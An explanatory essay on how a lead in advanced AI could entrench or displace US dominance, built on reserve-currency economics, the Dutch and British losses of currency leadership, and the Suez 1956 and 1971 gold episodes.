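# Advanced AI and the leading power: reserve currency, debt and rule-making

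## What a leading power gains from its currency, its debt and its rules

Since the Second World War, the United States has had enough military, economic and financial power to set terms for most other countries. Scholars call such a state a hegemon. The dollar is also the world's main reserve currency. Foreign central banks and investors hold dollars as savings, and firms pay each other in dollars even when neither is American. According to the Atlantic Council's *A strategy for dollar dominance* (2025), the country's superpower status and the dollar's role have reinforced each other for eight decades.

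Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, could disturb that arrangement. Definitions vary, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets the bar at human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. If the United States reaches AGI well before other countries, firms everywhere may have to rent machine labour from American companies and pay in dollars, and foreigners may become even keener to hold American debt. But the lead may last only six months before others copy it, or the leader may be China. AGI could strengthen or break the present order, in which the United States borrows in its own money and writes many of the rules. The outcome depends a good deal on why that order works.

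### Cheap borrowing

A small exporting country's central bank with $10 billion that it may need at short notice could buy bonds that pay 5% but would be hard to sell in a panic. If it buys US Treasury bonds that pay 3% instead, it gives up $200 million a year in interest. This is the convenience yield, the return investors give up to hold an asset because it is safe and easy to sell. Economists call such a bond a safe asset because its holders expect that it will keep its value in a crisis and that they will still be able to sell it.

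In his interview with Singh (2026), *Matteo Maggiori on Geoeconomic Power & the U.S. Dollar’s Role*, the Stanford finance professor pointed out that the dollar rose steeply in October 2008, in the middle of an American banking crisis. Foreigners who held dollars therefore had more wealth just when they needed it. Because dollar assets work as insurance in this way, people accept poor returns on them.

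The 2% in the example comes from Krishnamurthy (2026), which applies it to foreign holdings of dollar bonds, and it is on the high side. Maggiori puts estimates of the closely related "safety premium" between about 0.1% and 1.5%. At those rates, the central bank would give up less, between $10 million and $150 million a year.

When foreigners accept less interest to hold a country's currency or debt, the issuer saves the interest they forgo. This yearly gain is called seigniorage, and on Krishnamurthy's numbers it comes to about 1% of GDP for the United States. Some writers, including the Banque de France, use the word only for the profit on banknotes, which pay no interest. Private borrowers benefit as well as the Treasury. Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told the Hoover Institution (2025) that foreign demand for dollars also lowers the interest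 on American mortgages, car loans and student loans.

A small difference in interest rates matters a lot to a government with large debts. Interest, at rate *r*, raises the ratio of debt to GDP, and economic growth, at rate *g*, lowers it, so their combined effect depends on *r − g*. If debt equals a year's GDP, *r* is 4% and *g* is 3%, the government needs a surplus before interest of about 1% of GDP to keep the ratio steady. If *r* were one point lower, it would need no surplus. A technology that raised growth by one point would help the Treasury as much as a convenience yield of one point, provided it did not also push up interest rates.

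### Debt that others absorb

A country that can borrow at a low interest rate can't necessarily borrow a lot at that rate. How much debt the world will buy depends on the size of the country's economy as well as its trustworthiness. Maggiori remarks that nobody expects Switzerland to become the cornerstone of world finance, because its economy is too small.

Most countries that import more than they export must pay the difference in foreign currency, which they have to earn, borrow or take from their reserves. When those options run out, they raise interest rates, cut spending or let their currency fall. The United States pays in its own currency. Foreign sellers' dollars are then often invested in Treasury bonds, which lends the money back to the United States and allows the deficit to continue.

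Foreigners keep using the dollar out of habit and convenience. A Malaysian firm that wants Mexican pesos will usually sell its ringgit for dollars and then buy pesos with them, because those two markets are busier than the direct one between ringgit and pesos. *The International Monetary and Financial System* (Gourinchas, Rey and Sauzet, 2019) uses this example and reports that the dollar was on one side of 87.6% of all currency trades in 2016. As with a language, each user makes the dollar more useful to the next, so a leading currency is hard to displace.

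A leading power's position may let its government borrow more than its expected budget surpluses would support. *Exorbitant Privilege Gained and Lost* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the debts of successive hegemons with the value of the surpluses that lenders could expect. Between 1947 and 2020, American debt averaged 41% of GDP, while the expected surpluses were worth about 13% of GDP, even including seigniorage. On this account, investors were in effect lending the difference because of the country's position, and they withdraw the extra credit when that position weakens, as they did with the Dutch and the British.

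The exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on a discount rate that includes a risk premium of 3% a year. With a lower premium, the same surpluses would be worth more. But when the same premium is applied to Britain after 1947, when it had lost the leading role, the surpluses are worth more than its whole debt. So the method does not make every country look overborrowed, and such a bias does not explain the contrast between a leading power and a former one.

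Foreign demand also varies. Foreign investors held roughly 44% of public dollar bonds around 2014, but their share began to fall sharply in 2022 and has since been only 28–29%, according to NBER's *Valuing the Dollar’s Reserve Currency Status* (2026). A smaller share of a much larger debt can still be a lot of money, but American savers now finance a larger share than before.

### Freedom from outside constraint

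A government that never runs short of foreign money doesn't have to accept a foreign lender's conditions. The leading power can also shape the rules. The Bretton Woods system, which the United States largely dictated at the end of the Second World War, required other governments to fix their exchange rates against the dollar. According to Rogoff, the United States could do whatever it wanted, apart from keeping its pledge to exchange other governments' dollars for gold.

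Some political scientists define hegemony in terms of writing rules. The encyclopedia article *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity*, for example, defines it as a single state's leadership in creating and maintaining the fundamental rules of the international system. There is some quantitative evidence that hegemons do this. In *Hegemonic Globalization*, Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) assembled 77,000 international agreements from 1800 to 2020 and found that hegemons spur treaty-making and that trade tends to follow the treaties.

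A leading power can also shut other countries out of the payment system. Most international payments run through systems that are in the United States or under its influence. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use, is formally a Belgian cooperative, but Maggiori says the United States heavily influences how it operates. A country that loses access has few workable alternatives, and its manufacturers suffer along with its banks. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes Stephen Miran, an economic adviser to President Trump, on using "financial force instead of kinetic force". Rogoff is more skeptical of sanctions, which he compares to a medicine that wears off with long use, but he considers American intelligence services' access to financial data a considerable advantage.

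### How the advantages feed each other

*Global Hegemony and Exorbitant Privilege* (Pflueger and Yared, 2025) models the link between borrowing and military power. Two countries borrow abroad and spend some of the money on arms. War may break out in any period. The better-armed country will probably win, and the loser is ruined and repays nothing. Investors put a high value on bonds that still pay out after a war, so they charge the likely winner less interest. The lower rates let that country buy more arms, which makes its bonds even safer.

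During the wars against Napoleon, lenders across Europe trusted London, and their loans gave Britain a military edge over France. Recent data fit this pattern more loosely. Since 1980, other rich countries' borrowing rates have tended to rise relative to the US government's when newspapers report more geopolitical danger, with a correlation of 0.45.

In the model, the stability of a country's lead also depends on debt capacity, meaning how much a government can borrow before lenders expect default. When both countries have moderate debt capacity, whichever starts ahead stays ahead until a war displaces it. When both have high capacity, borrowing matters so much that investors' beliefs can become self-fulfilling. If enough investors expect the rival to prevail, it can borrow cheaply to arm itself, which makes it the safer investment. Leadership can then pass to the rival in peacetime.

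In this simple model, wars arrive at random and power is useful only for winning them. It leaves out the rules, which also reinforce the loop. According to Rogoff, American presidents have long used military protection as leverage to keep allies in the dollar system. People also save in a currency they need for payments. But the rules can work against the hegemon too, because each time it uses access to payments as a weapon, it gives somebody a reason to hold fewer dollars. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), countries that fear coercion spend money to become less dependent, and the hegemon can do better by committing to restraint.

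### What others pay, and what the hegemon pays

On 4 February 1965 President Charles de Gaulle of France complained at a press conference that the United States could settle its deficits partly with dollars it issued itself, whereas gold "has to be earned". Later that month his finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, called this an "exorbitant privilege". People often credit de Gaulle with the phrase, but Gourinchas and colleagues report that it appears nowhere in his speeches and trace it to a Giscard press conference that the writer Raymond Aron reported in *Le Figaro* on 16 February. OMFIF's *Giscard d'Estaing* (2020) notes that some experts instead credit Jacques Rueff, an economist who advised de Gaulle. The phrase now usually means the issuer's ability to borrow heavily and cheaply abroad in its own currency.

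"Hegemon tax" is not a standard term in economics and seems to have no founding text. A reader could take it to mean either a tax that the hegemon collects or one that it pays. It makes sense to use the phrase only for what other countries give up, through lower returns and rules set by someone else, because one state is the hegemon. The hegemon's own costs can then be called the burden of the reserve role.

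The hegemon tax includes the $200 million that the small central bank forgoes, but also costs that are not payments to anyone. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two competing hegemons, one of which uses its power to demand that third countries stop buying from the other. A country that gives up a cheaper supplier to comply pays more for its imports, even though the United States receives nothing.

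A dominant currency also burdens the country that issues it. Rogoff thinks the largest burden is the strong military that the currency requires. His interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, objected that the United States might want much the same forces without the currency, and Rogoff agreed that nobody can cleanly separate the two. Foreign demand for reserves also pushes up the dollar, which hurts American exporters. Miran considers this a serious cost, but Rogoff sees only a little truth in the argument, since the dollar has been weak at times when it was at least as dominant as it is now.

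Losses in a crisis are easier to measure. Americans own risky assets abroad, while foreigners own safe ones in the United States, so a crash moves wealth from Americans to foreigners. Gourinchas, Rey and Andreolli (2025), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty*, put the American loss between late 2007 and early 2009 at $1.9 trillion, about 14% of GDP. They treat the privilege as an insurance premium that the world pays in good years and the loss as the payout. If they are right, some of what looks like a tax on other countries is a payment for insurance. How much depends on whether those countries could have bought the same protection elsewhere, and for most of the past eighty years they could not.

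### Public good, extraction or network

Scholars who disagree about that last point have tended to fall into three schools. The economist Charles Kindleberger held that a hegemon supplied public goods: an open market for goods that nobody else would buy, lending in bad times and a lender of last resort. This view became hegemonic stability theory. According to Cohen's *International Political Economy* (2008), the name came from Robert Keohane, who did not accept the theory. The extraction school holds that the leading state uses its position to take from the others. Stephen Walt's *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026) gives that view a recent label. A third group, which includes Maggiori, holds that the power comes from networks of finance and trade and lasts as long as others lack a substitute.

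The network view makes the most specific prediction. Maggiori argues that if China's share of international currency use rose from 3% to 10%, the dollar would still dominate, but a country the size of Russia or Brazil would have an alternative when Washington threatened it. Most of the loss of American leverage would therefore not show up in market shares.

### Entrenchment or displacement

The entrenchment hypothesis is that a lead in AI makes the existing hegemon stronger. In CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar*, Benjamin Jensen wants the United States to have AI output priced in dollars, much as oil has been. He expects this to support demand for dollars, lower borrowing costs and permit larger deficits. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could reach a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate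 everyone else, through economic growth alone. The forum essay *Will there be an AI hegemon* predicts an American hegemon if the passage to superintelligence is fast enough.

The displacement hypothesis is that AI weakens the United States or lets another power take its place. The usual route is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other countries through trade, copying, theft or independent work. A rival may also have more electricity or more compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI). Or the United States may borrow so heavily to stay ahead that its lenders lose confidence.

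RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) includes two scenarios that differ in how widely AGI spreads. In "The New '90s", centralised development empowers the United States while others trail behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development empowers its rivals, above all China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, warn that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage could drive a dangerous race, whether or not the advantage exists.

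Pflueger and Yared's model allows both outcomes, because technology can make one country stronger at any given level of spending. A wide technological gap leaves a rival little chance of overtaking, but when the gap is narrow and debt capacity is high, the outcome depends partly on the bond market. Historical evidence on how long earlier technological leads lasted, and on whether lenders abandoned a declining hegemon before its defeats or only after them, can help show which outcome is more likely. Some humility is in order, though, because the scholars who began the debate on hegemony in the 1970s shared the mistaken belief that American dominance was already in decline.

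## How the Dutch, and then the British, lost the leading currency

The leading currency has changed hands twice since 1700, passing from Amsterdam to London between 1780 and about 1815, and from London to New York between 1914 and 1945. Both times, the old leader had borrowed more cheaply than its rivals for generations, and its lenders lost more than half their money in real terms. Major wars ran through both periods, so it is hard to separate the harm they did from earlier weaknesses.

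### From Amsterdam to London

In the eighteenth century, the money that merchants across Europe trusted most was the bank florin, which existed only as entries in the ledgers of the Bank of Amsterdam. The Bank opened in 1609 to settle merchants' bills. A merchant who sold good silver coin to the Bank received florins in his account and a receipt, which let him buy the coin back within six months for a small fee. From 1683 the Bank gave coin only to people with receipts. Anyone else who wanted coin had to sell florins in the market, where the Bank kept the price steady by buying and selling coin.

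Foreigners left large sums in Amsterdam. *Dutch Treat* (2025), published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, draws on the ledgers of Hope & Co., the country's largest private finance house. Between 1770 and 1775 the firm had more than 1,200 active foreign clients, and most of their balances earned no interest. These interest-free balances made up about two-thirds of Hope's liabilities and may have brought in 15–25% of its profits. Hope could expect to earn 3–4% on the money, so by forgoing interest its clients were paying an early, private form of the hegemon tax. When a financial crisis hit Amsterdam in 1772–73, foreign deposits at Hope rose, much as the dollar rose in the American banking crisis of 2008.

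The government borrowed cheaply too. The provinces owed most of the public debt, and the largest of them, Holland, paid on average 1.5 percentage points less interest on long-term bonds than the British government did before 1794. For much of the century, Holland owed more than 200% of its GDP.

Britain and the Dutch Republic went to war at the end of 1780. *Death of a Reserve Currency* (Quinn and Roberds, 2015) reconstructs the Bank of Amsterdam's balance sheet month by month through the crisis that followed. The Bank bought coin to put money into an unsettled market and lent heavily to the Dutch East India Company, which could not repay because the war had disrupted its trade. By 1783 the florin was losing value, and the Bank tried to support it by selling coin but had too little to sell. By 1784 the Bank was insolvent as a central bank, meaning that even with its future income it could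 not both meet its commitments and keep the florin stable.

In 1790 the Bank of Amsterdam tried to cut the value of its money by 9% against silver. Merchants protested, and over the next two years the city put in new capital instead. It then took much of that capital back for its own needs. French armies conquered the country in 1795, and the Bank closed for good in 1820.

Holland's bondholders also lost heavily. By 1794 their bonds sold for 70% less than face value, and in 1810, when France annexed the country, the government stopped paying two-thirds of the interest. In Pflueger and Yared's yield series, Dutch rates rose after the war of 1780 and rose further after the French invasion, and from then on Britain borrowed at lower rates than the Dutch.

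### From London to New York

Sterling's decline is easier to follow in bond yields, because most rich countries were on the gold standard before 1914. If investors believe two currencies will stay fixed to gold, a difference in yields can't reflect an expected fall in one currency against the other. Chen and colleagues compared British yields with those of up to fifteen other gold-standard countries. The others paid 1.10 percentage points more than Britain on long-term debt between 1873 and 1914, and 0.55 points more between 1925 and 1931. After 1950, other rich countries paid 0.68 points less than Britain, though this comparison is rougher because the gold standard was gone.

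Before 1914 the gap was wider on short-term debt, at 1.46 points, than on long-term debt. This suggests a convenience yield on British bonds, because fear that the other countries would default should affect long-term debt most. Some of the early gap may still reflect that fear.

The two world wars caused most of the damage to British finances. The government's deficit before interest averaged 34% of GDP a year in the first war and 22% in the second. Britain left the gold standard in 1914, returned in 1925 and left for good in 1931. In 1932 it cut the interest on a large war loan from 5% to 3.5%, and in 1934 it told the United States it would defer payment on its debts from the first war. After inflation, one pound put into British government bonds at the end of 1913 was worth 39 pence by 1920. A pound put in at the end of 1939 was worth 27 pence forty years later.

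The dollar overtook the pound before the Second World War. Flandreau and Eichengreen (2010), in *The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, and the rise of the dollar*, dated the change in the credit that finances international trade to the First World War and the years just after it. The Federal Reserve helped by acting as a market maker, a dealer always ready to trade. Chitu, Eichengreen and Mehl (2012), in *When did the dollar overtake sterling as the leading international currency?*, found that the dollar was ahead in international bond markets by 1929. Both dates are earlier than most economists had supposed. Flandreau and Eichengreen see the episode as evidence against the view that a currency's status depends mainly on the size of its home market.

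In both successions, Quinn and Roberds see a loss of trade, then a costly war, then a second crisis that ended the currency's leading role. The main difference is that sterling survived in a smaller role, while the bank florin disappeared.

### How much of the debt did surpluses cover?

Chen and colleagues compared Dutch and British debt, like American debt, with the value of the surpluses (before interest) and seigniorage behind it. In its simplest form the calculation is

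*backing = (average surplus + seigniorage) × multiple*,

where the multiple is roughly 1 divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Britain between 1729 and 1914 had an average surplus of 2.39% of GDP and seigniorage of 0.29%. With a real discount rate of 6.3% and growth of 1.6%, the multiple is about 21, so the backing was worth 56% of GDP. Actual debt averaged 86%.

Averages miss the fact that governments tend to run surpluses after a war to pay for it. A fuller version therefore forecasts taxes and spending each year from inflation, interest rates, growth, share prices and the budget itself. It raises the British figure to 61% of GDP. These are the results for all three countries:

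| Borrower | Position | Average surplus before interest, % of GDP | Share of debt covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland, 1601–1794 | Leader | 2.4 | 63% |
| Netherlands, 1817–1914 | Former leader | 3.3 | 102% |
| Britain, 1729–1914 | Leader for much of the period | 2.4 | 71% |
| Britain, 1947–2020 | Former leader | 1.8 | 160% |
| United States, 1793–1914 | Not yet leader | 0.5 | 149% |
| United States, 1947–2020 | Leader | below 0.1 | 32% |

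While each country led, some of its debt was not covered by the surpluses that lenders could expect. On average, it had no such debt when it did not lead. The uncovered debt averaged 44% of GDP for Holland, 25% for Britain and a little over a quarter for the United States, so the American amount is not unusual. American debt is unusual in how weakly it has followed expected surpluses. The correlation between the two since 1947 is 0.05, compared with 0.94 for Holland and 0.71 for Britain.

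The estimates favour the borrower because they treat tax revenue as no riskier than GDP. Tax revenue falls faster than GDP in bad times, and riskier income is worth less. When Chen and colleagues added the colonies' budgets and debts to Britain's, the covered share fell by about four percentage points, because most colonies ran small deficits.

The British result is nonetheless the weakest of the three. With a risk premium of 2% a year instead of 3%, surpluses and seigniorage would have covered 90% of British debt before 1914. A large gap would remain only around the end of the Napoleonic wars, when uncovered debt reached about 50% of GDP. Even in the main estimate, backing was close to debt from about 1870. So Britain seems to have used its extra credit mostly in the two generations after Waterloo, and to have had little of it left to lose when the dollar overtook the pound. The American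 result is much more robust, since in the simple version of the calculation the same change in premium raises the backing to only 15% of GDP.

Chen and colleagues emphasize *relative* fiscal strength, meaning how a government's finances compare with those of the next-best borrower. A high level of debt doesn't by itself explain why a country lost its position. Holland owed more than twice its GDP for decades before the crisis. British debt approached 175% of GDP in the first half of the nineteenth century, just as Britain was becoming the leader, and the country paid it down over a century of surpluses.

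One possible explanation for why investors held the uncovered debt is a bubble that could in principle last forever, in which each lender counts on selling to the next. Chen and colleagues doubt this because the privilege did end, with heavy losses, and rational lenders should have allowed for that. They think investors paid too much. On its own this argument relies on hindsight, since two disasters in three centuries don't show that the price was wrong when people paid it. Their better argument is that the losses came during and just after great wars, when savers could least afford them. An asset that fails at such times should pay a higher return than others, but the leader's bonds paid a lower one.

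Holland fits the pattern less well in one respect, because well-off Dutch families owned most of its public debt, whereas foreigners held much of the later leaders' debt. Foreign merchants supported Amsterdam's position by keeping idle balances at firms like Hope, but it was mainly Dutch savers who accepted low interest from the government and took the losses at the end.

### Lenders and the expected victor

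Pflueger and Yared start from three observations about war and credit. One is the pattern in yields just described, that military leaders borrow more cheaply. Another is that this advantage grows when war seems more likely. To measure this, they subtracted the American three-year yield from the average for six rich countries (Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain) and compared the gap with an index of geopolitical risk for every month from January 1980 to November 2023. The correlation was 0.45, so the two series share about a fifth of their variation. Because Pflueger and Yared smoothed the index over twelve months, the 44 years contain only a handful of separate scares, such as the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the war in Ukraine. The link is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than a sample of over 500 months would suggest.

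They also observe that losers of wars devalue their debt more than winners do. In the ten years after the Second World War, prices rose by an average of 33% a year in Austria, Germany, Italy and Japan, compared with 4% in the United States. After the First World War, inflation in Austria and Germany averaged 384 million percent a year, mostly because of the German hyperinflation.

This comparison leaves out Britain, which won both wars and still cut the real value of its bonds by 61% between 1913 and 1920. In the nineteenth century, Austria, Russia and Turkey cut the silver in their coins by half or more, mostly during the Napoleonic wars, while Britain cut it by only 6%. But Austria and Russia also won those wars, so victory alone doesn't explain the difference. The data better fit the narrower claim that the *leading* power devalues less than others while it leads.

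Pflueger and Yared's loop between credit and arms has four parts.

1. **Strength.** A country's military strength is the stock of arms it has built up, part of which wears out each period. One country may also have a fixed advantage, such as geography or better technology. If the two are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one unit raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a lead of two units raises it to 88%.
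2. **Bond prices.** Since a defeated country repays nothing, a promise to repay 1 sells for *q = 1 − φ + φθw*, where *φ* is the chance of war in each period, *w* is the borrower's chance of winning it, and *θ* is how much more lenders value money in wartime than in peace. Suppose the chance of war is 10% and lenders value wartime money twice as highly. A country with three chances in four of winning then raises 105 for each 100 it promises, and its rival raises 95.
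3. **Debt capacity.** A government that defaults in peacetime loses a set share of its revenue. Lenders stop lending at the point where default would cost it less than repayment.
4. **Arms.** Defeat is so terrible that both governments borrow up to this limit and spend everything on arms.

How far the loop runs depends on how much bond revenue a country gains from one more unit of military lead. This gain is larger when debt capacity is high, when war is likely and when lenders care a lot about being repaid in wartime. The three regimes are clearest for two evenly matched countries whose arms wear out at 10% per period.

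When debt capacity is low, one more unit of lead brings in less than 0.1 units of revenue. Any lead wears away faster than cheap credit can rebuild it, so the countries drift back to equality wherever they start. If one of them has a fixed advantage, it ends up moderately ahead, again regardless of the starting position.

With intermediate capacity, the gain is between 0.1 and 1. Cheap credit then replaces worn-out arms quickly enough for the leader to keep its lead until it loses a war, which destroys both sides' arsenals and the loser's revenue.

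When capacity is high, the gain is above 1, so an expected lead pays for itself at once. Lenders' beliefs can therefore become self-fulfilling. Even then, the challenger can replace the leader in peacetime only if arms wear out fast enough for it to catch up. Pflueger and Yared suggest that a shift from expensive fighter planes to cheap, replaceable drones would make this more likely.

If the leading country has a large fixed advantage, such as a wide lead in technology, a rival needs more debt capacity to overtake it by borrowing. A country that can borrow more than its rival has a similar advantage, as Britain did over Napoleon's France.

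### Did finance lead or follow?

Finance seems to have come early in the rise of a hegemon. Cheap long-term credit helped the Dutch build the world's largest navy in the first half of the seventeenth century, while the Spanish crown, with its record of defaults, had to borrow short-term at higher rates.

Dutch finance weakened half a century after Dutch trade and only shortly before the Republic's final defeat. Holland had begun to lose its lead in trade by the 1730s. Between 1720 and 1770, Dutch investors bought a sizeable share of the British government's new debt, so the old leader's savings were helping to finance the next one. Yet foreigners were still adding to their deposits in Amsterdam in 1772–73, and the florin slipped only in 1783, after more than two years of war with Britain. Holland's bonds collapsed before the French conquest, and Chen and colleagues stress that the bonds'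 market value had been falling towards the value of their backing for years. But France had been at war with the Republic since 1793, so a bondholder in 1794 did not need much foresight to sell.

Sterling similarly remained the leading currency while the American economy grew far faster than the British one and Britain's industrial lead shrank. But after the First World War strained British finances, sterling declined before Britain's political power did. The dollar led in international bond markets by 1929, when Britain still ruled its empire, and 27 years before the Suez crisis showed how much Britain depended on American money.

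Interest rates would not have helped anyone predict the successor. Britain paid higher interest than Holland for most of the eighteenth century, and was still doing so when it went to war with Holland. The United States paid more than Britain for most of the nineteenth. For about five years just before the First World War, German imperial bonds outperformed British ones. Pflueger and Yared suggest that lenders may have expected Germany to win, and add that in their model the expected victor can still lose. That is true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because a defeat of the favourite can be put down to bad luck.

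The move from London to New York is harder for the model to explain, because Britain lost its lead to the United States, its ally in two wars that both countries won. The paper answers that the rivals in the model could also be allies, as long as lenders expect the stronger one to be more likely to repay after the war. This keeps the link between strength and credit but drops the part of the argument in which lenders back one country to defeat the other.

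Miao Yanliang, chief strategist at the Chinese investment bank CICC and formerly chief economist at the agency that manages China's foreign reserves, gives war a smaller role in *From Spanish silver to SWIFT, the forces that make currencies rule*. He names the economy, financial markets, institutions and technology as the four main forces behind a leading currency. He counts military power as only "half a force" because it can protect existing trust but cannot create it. His view fits sterling, which lost its place while Britain was undefeated. It fits the florin less well, since the Bank made the loans that ruined it in response to one war, and a foreign army ended the state behind the currency.

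The Dutch and British cases both involved wars large enough to strain any government, so they cannot show how a leading currency falls in peacetime. In both, an established leader kept its credit until a war broke it. This is a slower pattern than the sudden shift that Pflueger and Yared describe at high debt capacity, in which lenders change their minds and power shifts as a result.

Both successions also depended on the existence of an alternative market. Dutch savers could buy British bonds, and by the 1920s traders who had relied on London could borrow in New York. Mindy Xiaolan, one of Chen's co-authors, says in McCombs School of Business' *History Offers Warning on Dollar and Deficits* that the dollar currently benefits from a lack of competition, since China and the eurozone have economic troubles of their own. Lenders who lose confidence in the United States can demand higher interest,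 but for now they would struggle to find another market large enough to hold their savings.

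## Suez in 1956, gold in 1971, and who is bound by the rules

In 1956 Britain still issued a currency that much of the world used, but it could not afford a war that Washington opposed. In 1971 the United States stopped converting foreign governments' dollars into gold, which broke the central promise of the monetary system it had designed, yet the dollar remained the leading reserve currency. Both governments had promised to hand over something they could not print, which was dollars for Britain and gold for the United States.

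### The run on sterling

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956. Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October under a plan made with Britain and France, which attacked Egypt two days later. On 2 November the UN General Assembly passed an American resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

Boughton (2001), the IMF's official historian, reports in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* that Britain's current account was in surplus throughout 1956 and 1957. The trouble came from Britain's role as a banker. The Bank of England had to keep the pound within 1% of $2.80, so when holders sold enough pounds to push the price down to $2.78, it had to buy them with dollars. Many foreigners had pounds to sell, because sterling financed about half the world's trade. They risked little by selling, since they would profit if Britain devalued and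 could buy their pounds back at much the same price if it didn't. The Bank treated $2 billion as the minimum for its reserves, because it thought markets would take anything lower as a sign of devaluation.

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Harold Macmillan, gave Parliament the monthly losses on 4 December, in a statement printed in Hansard (1956). Kunz (1990), a historian at Yale, supplies the losses within November. Together they give this path:

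| Date in 1956 | Gold and dollar reserves, $ million | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 2,385 | Before the nationalisation |
| 30 September | 2,328 | Britain had just sold the Trinidad Oil Company |
| 31 October | 2,244 | The Anglo-French attack began |
| About 7 November | 2,159 | Britain had just accepted a ceasefire |
| 16 November | 2,044 | Macmillan asked the American ambassador about loans |
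| 30 November | 1,965 | Troops were still in Egypt |

The Trinidad sale brought in about $173 million. Without it, the reserves would have fallen below the floor in the first week of November. Excluding that money, Britain lost $616 million, or 26% of its reserves, between August and November, according to Hansard's *Gold and Dollar Reserves* (1956). Naef's *The Bank on the Market* (2022) uses dealing records to show that the Bank of England sold more dollars that November than in any other month from 1952 to 1958.

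### The American condition

Macmillan had sounded out the US Treasury Secretary, George Humphrey, in September. Humphrey promised nothing, but Macmillan went home confident. Ambassador Aldrich's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1956) reports that on 16 November, ten days after the ceasefire, Macmillan still hoped to borrow about $600 million against American securities that the British Treasury owned and $400–500 million from the IMF.

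The Americans wanted the troops out, though Macmillan had assumed that a ceasefire would satisfy them. Humphrey replied that the United States would support Britain when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". On 22 November Macmillan tried again, in a message that the National Archives reproduces as *Suez and the United States* (1956). He warned Humphrey that an economic disaster would be a major victory for the communists, but Humphrey did not change his position.

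By 1 December the British government had run out of alternatives. The British Cabinet's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet at 10 Downing Street* (1956) record Macmillan's warning that at least another $300 million would go in December, much of it to pay debts due that month. He expected no fundamental improvement without "re-establishing normal political relations with the United States", and he had to publish the November figure on the 4th.

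On 3 December Britain announced its withdrawal. Humphrey had been insisting that Britain draw no more than $561 million from the IMF, because a larger sum might start a run on the IMF. That day he astonished his British visitors by proposing $561 million at once and another $739 million on stand-by. The total of $1.3 billion equalled two-thirds of Britain's remaining reserves, and speculators gave up.

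Two legal obstacles to helping Britain eased within the same few days. The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, prohibited loans to finance a "large and sustained" outflow of capital. The IMF's staff acknowledged in their report that Britain essentially faced such an outflow, but the board approved the loan on 10 December, with only Egypt abstaining. The other obstacle was a clause in the American loan of 1945 that let Britain skip interest in hard years. The two treasuries had been discussing its meaning for two years. The US Treasury now agreed to ask Congress to amend the clause, which would save Britain about $82 million on the December payment.

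### How much did the money matter?

The run did not by itself force the ceasefire of 6 November. Britain lost $85 million in the first week of November, less than 4% of its reserves. According to Macmillan's memoirs and his authorised biographer, he told the Cabinet that Britain had lost £100 million, or $280 million, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was helping to dump sterling. Kunz found that American official holdings of sterling fell by only £4 million in the last quarter of the year. She concludes that Macmillan knowingly misled his colleagues. Other historians deny that he lied. The £100 million is close to the loss for all of November, which nobody could have known on the 6th, so he may have confused the week's loss with the month's when he wrote his memoirs.

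Some historians give the financial pressure less weight. They point to the UN vote and to the breadth of American hostility, of which the IMF money was only one part. France's experience partly supports them, because France also withdrew even though the franc was not convertible and faced little speculation. But France could hardly have stayed in Egypt alone. Financial pressure explains the British withdrawal in December much better than it explains the ceasefire. By December there was a real run on sterling, the reserves were below the floor and no other lender could supply enough dollars in time.

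Some historians also doubt that Suez changed much. In their view, it confirmed a dependence that British officials already understood, and Britain's later retreat from its overseas commitments had more to do with the cost of defence and slow population growth. The history of sterling is consistent with this view. Avaro argues in *Zombie International Currency* that after 1945 other countries kept using the pound only because Britain applied exchange controls and diplomatic pressure. Foreign savers had once provided Britain with cheap credit, but by 1956 many wanted their money back.

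### The end of gold in 1971

Under the Bretton Woods system, the United States had promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. In 1949 it had about $24 billion of gold, far more than it needed. By August 1971 it had about $10 billion, and foreign governments and central banks held more than three times that amount in dollars.

The Belgian-American economist Robert Triffin had explained the problem in 1960. As world trade grew, other countries needed larger reserves. Miners could not supply enough gold, so the extra reserves had to be mostly dollars, and each additional dollar meant less gold to back the rest. The world would run short of reserves if the United States stopped sending dollars abroad, but if it continued, other countries would stop believing its promise to exchange them for gold. Spending on the Vietnam War and on social programmes at home, and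 the inflation that followed, hastened the end of that promise.

The promise to exchange dollars for gold lasted as long as it did partly because Washington discouraged its allies from asking for gold. In 1967, when West Germany relied on American troops for its defence, the head of its central bank pledged in writing not to exchange dollars for gold. France, which had started to withdraw from NATO's military command in 1966, had for years been exchanging its dollars for gold.

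An ordinary country in this position would have raised interest rates and cut spending until its deficit closed. American unemployment was already about 6%, and President Richard Nixon faced an election in 1972. On 15 August 1971 he suspended the sale of gold to foreign governments, froze wages and prices for 90 days and put a 10% surcharge on imports. He used the surcharge to press Japan, West Germany and others to raise the value of their currencies, so that they would do the adjusting. His Treasury Secretary, John Connally, told European ministers that the dollar was "our currency, but it's your problem". The other countries agreed in December, and Nixon lifted the surcharge.

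The December deal also raised the official gold price to $38 an ounce, but the United States still refused to sell at that price. A central bank with $1 billion could in principle have claimed about 28.6 million ounces of gold that July. At the new price its dollars were worth 26.3 million ounces, or 8% less, and it could no longer claim any. This is an unusually clear example of the hegemon tax, although a central bank that had held Treasury bonds for years had earned interest, which gold does not pay.

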